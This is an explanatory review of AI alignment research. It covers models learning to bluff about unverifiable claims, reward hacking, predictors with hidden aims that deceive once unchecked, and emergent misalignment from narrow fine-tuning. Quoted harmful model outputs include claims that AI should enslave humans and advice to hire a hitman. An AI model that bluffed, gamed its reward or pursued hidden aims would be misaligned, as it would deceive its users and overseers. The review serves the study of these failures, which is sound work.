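*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model is rewarded for a claim that the checker can't verify. The model judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm the answer "correct", but the model is rewarded for it anyway. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ only if the model finds a failing input, which happens with probability $p$.

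The training algorithm generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose that four answers are bluffs that earn 1 each, and four are attempts that earn 0.9 on average. The group's average is 0.95, so training pushes the model towards bluffing. This suggests that honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two small code models, on logic puzzles, and on maths problems where "I don't know" replaced the bluff. They define collapse as an honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for one. No run above the threshold collapsed, but most runs well below it did.

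Just below the threshold, two rewards with the same expected value at the start could lead to opposite policies, depending on whether honest effort could improve. On the easier logic puzzles, with $pr/b=0.95$, all four runs with a real checker first became less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty as the model got better at producing answers that passed. In four control runs, honest verdicts were rewarded at random, with the average reward fixed at its starting value, and honesty collapsed in all four.

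A larger reward for the honest verdict also made the two code models report bugs in more of the correct programs. With $pr/b=3$, they called only 45% and 52% of these programs correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74% before training.

These experiments give the instrumental policy strictly more reward, so they correspond to Christiano's case of errors in the training signal. They don't show which policy a model learns when both earn the same reward, but they do show that a model can still represent the truth after it stops reporting it. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe that distinguished the two kinds of logic puzzle, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of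 the puzzles on which the models were bluffing. Correcting the cutoff would require correct labels, which people don't have when the information is inaccessible.

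## Universal priors and predictors with aims of their own

Christiano also worries about predictors that, unlike the instrumental policy, have aims beyond a good score and predict well only while that serves those aims. In 2016 he argued that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, would give such predictors a lot of influence, and he later extended the argument to neural networks. Solomonoff induction has an explicit prior, so much of the argument consists of counting bits.

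### A prior over every program

Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964. Its hypotheses are computer programs. Imagine writing a program by flipping a coin for each bit and then running whatever comes out. The universal prior $P(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. Leaving out some technicalities,

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,\text{ prints }x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Solomonoff induction updates this prior on the data so far and predicts what comes next. To predict the next bit after 0101, for example, one compares $P(01010)$ with $P(01011)$. If the shortest program for the first string has 20 bits and the shortest for the second has 25, the odds are roughly 32 to 1.

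The prior is called universal because, for every computable predictor $Q$, there is a constant $c>0$ such that

$$P(x)\;\ge\;c\,Q(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. The sum over programs equals a weighted sum over a class of predictors that includes every computable one. $Q$ is in this class and no term is negative, so the sum is at least $Q$'s weight times $Q(x)$. If describing $Q$ takes 200 bits, $c$ is about $2^{-200}$.

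Taking logarithms turns this into a guarantee about prediction errors:

$$-\log_2 P(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 Q(x)+\log_2\frac1c.$$

Each side is a total loss in bits. A predictor loses 1 bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and more when it gave a lower probability. So $P$ loses at most 200 bits more than $Q$ over a sequence of any length. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0002 bits per prediction. Sterkenburg also gives the theorem that when a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

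The guarantee is almost useless when data are scarce. A predictor that gives every bit even odds loses 200 bits over the first 200 predictions, so the inequality guarantees no better performance than that over the same stretch. It also limits only the total loss, so it doesn't rule out a single enormous mistake.

The prior also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds only a constant to the length of each program, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and on some sequences two universal priors never come to agree. Nor can any computer carry out the method. Sterkenburg proves this by taking any computable predictor and building a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can print this sequence, but the predictor never learns it, so it is not universal.

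### Direct and indirect programs

A universal prior contains programs that themselves act as priors. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up language called python^10, which is Python except that programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. A program with 1,000 such characters would need 10,000. But Python's "exec" command runs any text in quotation marks as a program. Typing "exec" takes 40 characters, and the original program can follow in quotation marks, for a total of about 1,040. For nearly every task, the shortest program in python^10 is therefore a Python program in a short wrapper. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, these programs would bypass it.

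Christiano argues that a reasoning agent could serve as "exec". Drawing programs at random is not a very good way to predict the world, even in a sensible language. An agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could do better by thinking, for instance by ignoring all worlds in which it doesn't exist or its actions make no difference, which leaves more probability for the others. So two kinds of program can predict the same data: a direct program, which describes the world, and an indirect program, which describes an agent that works out the world using its own, better prior.

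Suppose that the direct program takes 200 bits. Suppose also that it takes 60 bits to specify the agent, and that the agent's prior gives the world a probability of $2^{-100}$. Then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the indirect route}}{\text{weight of the direct route}}=\frac{2^{-(60+100)}}{2^{-200}}=2^{40}\approx10^{12}.$$

Before any data arrive, the agent is 140 bits ahead. It loses 100 of them through poor predictions while it finds out which world it is in, leaving it 40 ahead. After that, both programs make the same predictions, so more data don't change the odds. If it took 100 bits to specify the agent, the two routes would have equal weight, and if it took 140, the direct route would be ahead by a factor of $2^{40}$. The indirect route has more weight only if the agent saves more bits than it takes to specify. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

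### When nobody can check the predictions

An agent that wants influence over the people who use its predictions has a reason to predict well, just like an agent that cares only about accuracy, because poor predictions would reduce its weight and therefore its influence. Christiano argues that many aims make good prediction useful for a while, and that some of these aims may be simpler to specify than a desire for accuracy. Once nobody can check the predictions, or once a single false prediction is worth more to the agent than all its later influence, the agent may act in a way that people would regard as catastrophic.

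The loss guarantee does not prevent this. Suppose the agent has $2^{40}$ times the weight of the direct program, and on one important question it gives the true answer a probability of only $2^{-40}$. If these two programs are the only ones that matter, Solomonoff induction gives the true answer a probability of about $2^{-39}$. This mistake adds 39 bits of loss. The method had already lost about 160 bits more than the direct program, so its excess loss rises to 199 bits, just within the guaranteed 200. The mistake reduces the agent's weight to that of the direct program, and another like it would nearly eliminate the agent, but by then people have already acted on the false prediction.

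One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later switches must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. This is true when the switch is written into the program, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitators. Xu replies that an agent can decide for itself when to switch, so the program only has to describe the agent.

(Christiano also worries about agents that do aim at good predictions, because their idea of a good prediction may not extend to inaccessible information.)

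He concludes that people should give the outer system a better prior from the start. He considered many ways to keep the wrong prior and work around the consequences, but he thinks they would always be a struggle, because a system with a poor prior can easily end up using a better one that it has learned. If the outer prior itself gave the world a probability of $2^{-100}$, the direct route would take 100 bits and the route through the agent would still take 160, so using the agent would only add 60 bits. The outer prior need not be quite as good as the agent's. If it gave the world a probability of $2^{-130}$, the direct route would still be $2^{30}$ times as probable as the route through the agent.

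Christiano calls a prior competitive if, judged by people's considered beliefs, no prior the system could learn would predictably beat it. He accepts that a network with limited computing power will never have the ideal prior, and asks only that its prior be as good as its learning process allows. He is not sure this is possible, but finds it plausible enough to try first.

### Civilisations inside a program

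A written description of a mind would be far longer than the agent's 60 bits. Xu, following Christiano, suggests that a short program could instead simulate a universe in which minds evolve. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours, produces very complicated patterns from a few rules. If life evolved in a universe like this and spread, its inhabitants would control much of the grid.

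The program must also specify which part of the universe to read as its output, such as one cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who realised this could take control of cells that were likely to be read. They could make these cells match what somebody in another universe is about to observe, then change the output when that person has an important decision to make.

Such programs can be short because the universal prior counts only a program's length, not its running time. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person's surroundings, another simulates the whole universe from its beginning, and a third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The starting conditions of a universe may be much simpler than those of a room, so it isn't obvious which program is shortest.

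Xu estimates that describing a universe with intelligent life takes perhaps 16 bytes, with 6 for the rules of the Game of Life (the shortest version hobbyists have written in any language), 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the output cell. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

The inhabitants save bits by concentrating on the cases they want to influence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours these inhabitants, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the inhabitants can give the remaining cases between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ times as much probability, saving 30 to 40 bits.

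That saving is too small to make up for adding even an 80-bit universe to the program. Xu also argues that the observations that come with an important decision contain at least a million bytes, so 1,000 bytes for a universe is comparatively little. But this shows only that the other universe would be a small part of a very long program, not that including it would make the program shorter.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, identifies a further saving in bits. The universal prior does not assume that observations come from a camera or a brain. They might come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so a direct program needs bits to pick out a planet with observers. Inhabitants who only want to influence decision-makers consider only such planets, which saves most of those bits.

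The indirect route has an advantage only if this saving exceeds the bits needed to specify the other universe's laws. Wyeth is unsure whether it does, but thinks it can't exceed them by much. If intelligent life fills the other universe, that universe's laws are a short way to describe intelligence, and a direct program could use the same description to find the planet. On this view, the indirect route might have a slight advantage, but one like $2^{40}$ would be surprising.

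Some steps of the argument are therefore much better supported than others. The inequality and the loss guarantee are theorems, and python^10 demonstrates that indirect programs can win in a badly chosen language. Only an informal argument supports the claim that an agent could be the best route to our own world. The claim that simulated civilisations would want to influence the prior and would succeed is conjecture.

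### What the civilisations would have to manage

Life takes time to evolve, so the inhabitants could not control their universe's early output. Xu reports Christiano's reply that direct programs have the same problem. A program that predicts what someone types next has to specify when to begin reading, which takes bits whichever universe it simulates. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with pointing out that a difficulty remains, because very late times may be too complicated to specify, so intelligent life would have to evolve fairly quickly.

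Different civilisations would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. But Xu points out that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so a single simple civilisation could dominate any given version of the prior. Even 100 equally influential civilisations could avoid cancelling out by each acting at random with a probability of 1%. They would have to coordinate this without contact, and Wyeth doubts that they could reason about one another well enough.

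Simulating other universes would take enormous computing power. The universal prior does not penalise the program for this, but the inhabitants could use the power for something else. People could also penalise slow programs. The speed prior adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling adds one bit. In the earlier example, this would remove the agent's lead if its program ran $2^{40}$ times as long as the direct one. Xu thinks that the speed prior might help, but reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that it would not be enough. The fastest way to do a task may be to search for a second program and run it. Requiring the second program to be fast too would slow down the search, so the speed prior could still favour a program that contains a slow one with aims of its own.

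*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), raises the more basic problem that nobody inside a program can compute the universal prior. The inhabitants therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses it, so they could influence the prior but not work out what to do with that influence. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to run a universe until life evolves is very slow, so it would have almost no weight, and its inhabitants would have almost no influence on the approximation.

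A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist argued that small errors might change the outcome completely, because the simulated people use an approximation that contains simulated people with a cruder approximation, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small as the levels multiply. The commenter pointed to chess programs that play well even though they treat moves far ahead as random. Another participant said that going further required a proper mathematical model.

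Solomonoff induction becomes computable if it includes only programs below a certain length and running time. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter favoured this version because it keeps a form of the loss guarantee, which they expected to rule out predictors with their own goals. Another commenter disagreed, saying that such a predictor could have a low total error and still choose when to be wrong, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the guarantee would exclude it. The example with a loss of 199 bits supports this objection. The limit on running time would usually also exclude a full simulation of our universe, so even the direct programs would be approximations.

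Wyeth once rejected the whole argument, reasoning that if a good prior gives serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, people should too. He now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, because people know that the predictor is part of the world and Solomonoff induction leaves this out. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

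### An honest oracle with the same problem

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, presents a version of the argument that needs neither Solomonoff induction nor a hidden agent. People are deciding whether to go to war with some aliens or give in to them. They ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle honestly predicts the most likely observation. It calculates that for every real decision there could be millions of simulated ones, run by a civilisation that wants oracles to recommend giving in. In those simulations, the president will approve only if people gave in, so the oracle predicts approval for giving in.

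The oracle has no aims of its own in this story. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking it for probabilities, because people care about how much depends on an outcome as well as how likely it is. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The real case then matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, although its probability is only about one in a million. Weighting probabilities by what is at stake would protect people who knew how to ask for the weighted quantity and could trust the weights. Matolcsi adds that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least for some time.

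### Does anything carry over to trained networks?

Christiano thinks it does. Neural networks can also represent a very broad range of hypotheses, and he expects that a network trained to answer informal questions may do best by containing an agent that reasons about how people use language. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, random networks favoured compressible functions, which might seem to strengthen the connection.

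Sterkenburg is sceptical of such comparisons. One can describe any computable method as an approximation of Solomonoff induction by choosing the right programming language and limits on computation, so saying this of networks is uninformative. Every computable method also lacks universality, the one property that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should instead take the particular bias that Mingard and colleagues measured and ask which data it suits. He is criticising the hope that Solomonoff induction explains why networks generalise well, but his objection applies equally to using it to predict how they will generalise badly.

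Part of Christiano's argument still holds despite this, because an indirect route requires only a search broad enough to include a predictor with a better prior than the search itself, rather than a universal prior. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post gives a more ordinary example from game-playing programs, which combine a search through possible moves with a network that estimates the value of each position. If the network overrates something useful, such as money, the search will consider only plans that involve a lot of it. The program will then behave like an agent that wants money for its own sake, even though its stated goal is correct.

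The bit counts do not carry over to neural networks. The universal prior can include a simulated civilisation because it ignores running time, whereas a network has to produce each output with limited computation. Gradient descent also adjusts one set of weights rather than comparing all programs by length, so an agent could appear only if small improvements in prediction led towards it. Xu, Wyeth, nostalgebraist and Matolcsi argue from thought experiments, which cannot settle whether training takes such a path.

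Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would matter. He preferred to look for an approach to alignment that would work even if the problem did matter, so that safety would not depend on unknown facts about future AI systems.

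## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Researchers can test how a real language model generalises from a small dataset by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of behaviour and then asking it about something else. They have no such test for whether a simulated civilisation would tamper with a universal prior. Since 2025, several groups have found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers on subjects absent from the training examples, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

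### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues drew attention to the effect with an experiment described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning, and the requests never mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies the file and then lets every user of the computer change it.

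The original model rarely wrote insecure code. After fine-tuning, it did so on more than 80% of new coding requests, as it had been trained to do. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet, and told a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman.

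The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1. It also appears without code. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In their own second dataset, the answers were only lists of numbers. A model instructed to be evil had written them, so they often contained numbers like 666 and 911, but the instructions were not in the data. Models fine-tuned on these lists misbehaved most when a question was formatted like the training examples. Similarly, asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

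### The same code for a harmless reason

Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its data explicitly asked for security flaws, for example to teach a class. None of the three became misaligned in the way the original insecure-code model did.

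The third comparison is especially informative because only the requests changed. If GPT-4o had learned only to write insecure code, both versions of the data should have had the same effect on its answers to questions about boredom and husbands. So the model must also have learned from how the code related to the request. Giving a teacher a flawed program on request is helpful, but hiding the same flaw in a program for somebody who wanted working code is careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent, and not just the content of its answers, causes the misalignment.

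Bayes' rule shows how a reason for behaviour can be learned along with the behaviour. Take three descriptions of an assistant, with invented probabilities:

| Description | Insecure code when nobody asked for it | Insecure code on request | Answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2% | 80% | Harmless |
| Malicious | 80% | 80% | Harmful |
| Bad only at code | 80% | 80% | Harmless |

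Suppose that the malicious description starts at odds of one to a billion against the helpful one. Each piece of insecure code that nobody asked for multiplies those odds by 80/2, or 40. After $n$ examples,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid D)}=10^{-9}\times 40^{\,n},$$

so six examples are enough to put the malicious description ahead. If the users asked for the flaws, each example multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still one to a billion after 6,000 examples.

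The malicious assistant and the one that is bad only at code make the same predictions about every example, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. As with the two rules for recognising huskies, the result depends on the prior. GPT-4o ended up somewhere between the two assistants, much as the two-weight model gave a husky on grass a score of 0.5, though a person might have expected a programming exercise to affect only programming.

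A later result complicates the idea that the model learns an intention. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment from training data that contain nothing harmful. The data were questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still perceives malign intent in the odd answers. If so, a model can infer a quite different intent from the one a person would, which makes it hard to predict which data are safe.

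*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the harmless-reason control with GPT-4.1 and found that the reason had confined the misalignment to certain contexts without preventing it. The model behaved well on the ordinary questions, but showed significant misalignment when the questions contained cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

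### How much the starting model decides

Perhaps a model could learn the narrow rule just as easily, and ordinary training happens to miss it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to learn the narrow rule by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on risky financial advice. Some schedules gradually reduced the step size. Others raised it again at intervals, which might move the model from one solution to another.

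Zhang and colleagues then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had a lower training loss and behaved better on other subjects. The largest difference they found was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers, as noise would. No schedule gave clearly better broad alignment at the same training loss. In most cases, the better a model fit the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere. Betley and colleagues had already found that stopping early isn't a good solution, because a model's skill at the narrow task keeps improving after the misalignment begins. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have reached different solutions that all cause misbehaviour. They tried a handful of schedules on one model and one dataset, so a method that aims directly at the narrow rule might still find it.

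They also tested whether the starting model could be used to predict which questions would get harmful answers after the narrow fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on each test question and measured them along 150 directions. A linear model fitted to these measurements explained 20 to 50% of the variance in how harmless the later answers were. The activations contain no information about the fine-tuning data, so a substantial part of the pattern was there beforehand. The harmlessness scores of the purely pretrained model were less predictive. On the two larger sets of questions, their average correlation with the scores after fine-tuning was about 0.3, equivalent to 9% of the variance.

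The prior does not explain everything, since Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets gives noticeably different scores on the same questions. The correlations also cannot show what would have happened with a different prior. Some questions may leave more room for a harmful answer, whatever text the model was trained on.

### Changing the prior in an artificial language

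Finding out requires pretraining the same model several times on different text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made this practical by inventing a language and training GPT-2, a small, old type of model, from scratch.

The language has 64 hidden "steps", which play the role of ideas. Each step has a small grammar that can express it as several different strings of tokens. A domain, equivalent to a subject such as medicine, consists of 16 steps and a map of which steps can follow which. Each prompt expresses a random walk of three to six steps on this map. A task is a rule for turning the walk into an answer, and every task has two variants. In the easiest task, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first. In the hardest, each step belongs to one of two sets, which are never named to the model. Variant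 1 lists the walk's steps from the first set, and variant 2 lists those from the second. Askin and colleagues call variant 2 "misaligned", though neither variant is harmful.

They pretrained four models, in which variant 2 made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. Next, they trained each model for 3,000 steps to give variant 1 on every task in every domain, as a stand-in for safety training. Then came the narrow fine-tuning, only eight steps on variant 2 for one task in one domain. Finally, they counted how often the model gave variant 2 across all the other combinations of task and domain:

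| Narrow fine-tuning on | Variant 2 elsewhere | As a share of the rate on the trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest task | 15–18%, whatever the pretraining mix | 27–31%, whatever the pretraining mix |
| The hardest task | About 7% with the least variant 2 in pretraining, about 15% with the most | About 20%, rising to about 37% |

So pretraining on more of the bad variant made the effects of narrow training spread about twice as far, but only for the hard task. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see variant 2 of a hard task during pretraining to build the internal representations that let the behaviour carry over. In another version of their language, the effects of narrow training also spread further for tasks the model had already learned well.

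This experiment manipulates the prior directly, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it has only one model for each mix. The detailed results also give the raw rate of variant 2 rather than the increase over the model before narrow fine-tuning, so some of the difference for the hard task may have existed already. Askin and colleagues say whether the pattern holds in natural language is an open question.

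They did study natural language, though without changing the pretraining. They fine-tuned existing models on bad answers in one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sports) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. A developer who had accidentally trained a model on bad medical advice would therefore do better to check its financial advice before its medical summaries.

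### Personas, shared directions and forgetting

There are three main explanations of why narrow training spreads so far:

| Explanation | What narrow training changes | Does it require earlier safety training? |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Which of the characters in the pretraining text the assistant resembles | No |
| Shared directions | The strength of an internal feature that many harmful behaviours have in common | No |
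| Forgetting | The model's safety training, which wears away so that older behaviour returns | Yes |

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, or personas. Training on insecure code could therefore move the assistant towards a persona that would write such code, and the assistant would take on that persona's other habits too. Betley and colleagues describe an OpenAI study that split a model's activations into separate features. Training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

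*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises findings that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in their activations. The original researchers argue that a broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on the pretraining distribution than one confined to the task. If they are right, the implicit prior favours a malicious model over one that is bad only at code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing such a direction substantially reduced the misalignment.

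Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, defends the third view, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. If this were the whole explanation, a model with no safety training should be immune. Betley and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning, it answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a request to build a small web application. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than a safety-trained version of the same model, while the one trained on secure code did not. This shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require safety training, though the exact rates are uncertain because code that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

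Forgetting may still contribute. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, and it is hard to see what toxic persona a good chemistry answer would suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with stronger initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. Those models may have deteriorated more because they had more good behaviour to lose, or because that behaviour depended more heavily on a single shared direction. The paper also warns that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

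The first two explanations are compatible, since a direction may be how a network stores a persona. Zhang and colleagues describe the persona account as more high-level and correlational than mechanistic. Results from the artificial language suggest that human-like personas aren't necessary for the effect. The language's text contains no people, yet narrow training on one task still changed behaviour on others, and a single direction had a large influence. In one experiment, adding this direction to an aligned model at five times its natural strength cut variant 1 from 96% of answers to 23%. Subtracting it from a misaligned model raised variant 1 only from 55% to 64%. Perhaps the direction existed because the stand-in for safety training had taught variant 1 on every task at once. Real safety training also covers many subjects together, so it could create a similar direction.

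Some of the evidence behind all three explanations is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly restores alignment, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They also found that internal changes previously linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment shifted substantially when a different judge scored the same answers, and adds that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the one between two kinds of request for insecure code, are more trustworthy than the percentages because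 the same judge scores both sets of answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions a study in which training on insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Reward hacking and diluted data

Developers would not deliberately train a commercial assistant on 6,000 sabotaged programs, but bad examples can also arise through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses in production. This training rewards a model for passing automatic checks, so the model can come up with the bad behaviour itself.

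Dubiński and colleagues report that the Anthropic team found misalignment there too, and that some of it survived further training on human feedback, leaving a model that misbehaved only in certain contexts. This matters for the question of priors because it means emergent misalignment can arise without datasets designed to cause it, although most of the detailed experiments use such datasets.

In real training, any bad examples are also mixed with a much larger number of good ones. Betley and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found it at much lower proportions when they instructed the model to put its answers into a Python template. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of questions without this instruction and 25.0% of the same questions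 with it. With 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, and even 5% insecure code left some misalignment.

The trigger can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The harmless recipes had taught the model not to misbehave in some contexts, but its prior still determined its behaviour in others.

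Developers might instead try further training on good conversations. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat looked aligned on standard tests, but questions with cues from the code could still lead to misaligned answers. Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any subject and task restored good behaviour on a broad set of questions. The two results are consistent if the good data correct behaviour in the contexts that the test questions cover but not in some others.

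Even removing every bad example isn't enough to prevent misalignment. Askin and colleagues made a "teacher" model misaligned, had it answer harmless prompts, and kept only the answers that a judge found safe enough. A "student" copy of the original Llama model, trained on these answers, gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the teacher. In a related test, training on a misaligned teacher's solutions to maths problems raised the rate from 6.7% to 25.6%. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Someone reading the maths solutions would have no reason to expect them to affect medical advice. Askin and colleagues also cite evidence from production training, where removing the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed.

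### Pretraining on stories about good AI

If some of the prior comes from pretraining text, developers can try to change that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its pretraining data. The paper defines an alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when it plays a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

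Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with documents about AI, about 9% of the total, removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, on how AI systems act when the stakes are high. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. These documents were written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents discussed situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

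| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Adding documents about badly behaved AI removed this preference on the questions those documents covered but made no difference on the others. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. It also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from examples in which an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it than from no examples.

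All four models then had the same further training for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model trained on the good documents and 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, or even in a short extra stage afterwards, gave most of the benefit. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

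Not all the results fit the simple idea that a model adopts the behaviour described in its training text. After the further training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI chose fewer misaligned actions than the one pretrained on ordinary text, possibly because safety training can more easily correct behaviour that the model already represents clearly. The models were small by current standards, each condition had one pretraining run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

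Tice and colleagues' main finding on emergent misalignment was that their good documents did not prevent it. The example of the three assistants suggests why. Suppose the documents made the helpful description 1,000 times more probable and left the other two unchanged. The malicious description would then need eight examples of insecure code, instead of six, to overtake the helpful one. But the odds between "malicious" and "bad only at code", which determine how far the effects of the training spread, would not change.

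### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the fine-tuning data instead. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then use the fine-tuned model without that instruction. Tan and colleagues first tried this on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but adding the instruction to the Spanish examples made it reliably answer in French.

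Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely removed emergent misalignment in three settings (insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes), and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similar-looking one that mentioned writing code but not errors had no protective effect.

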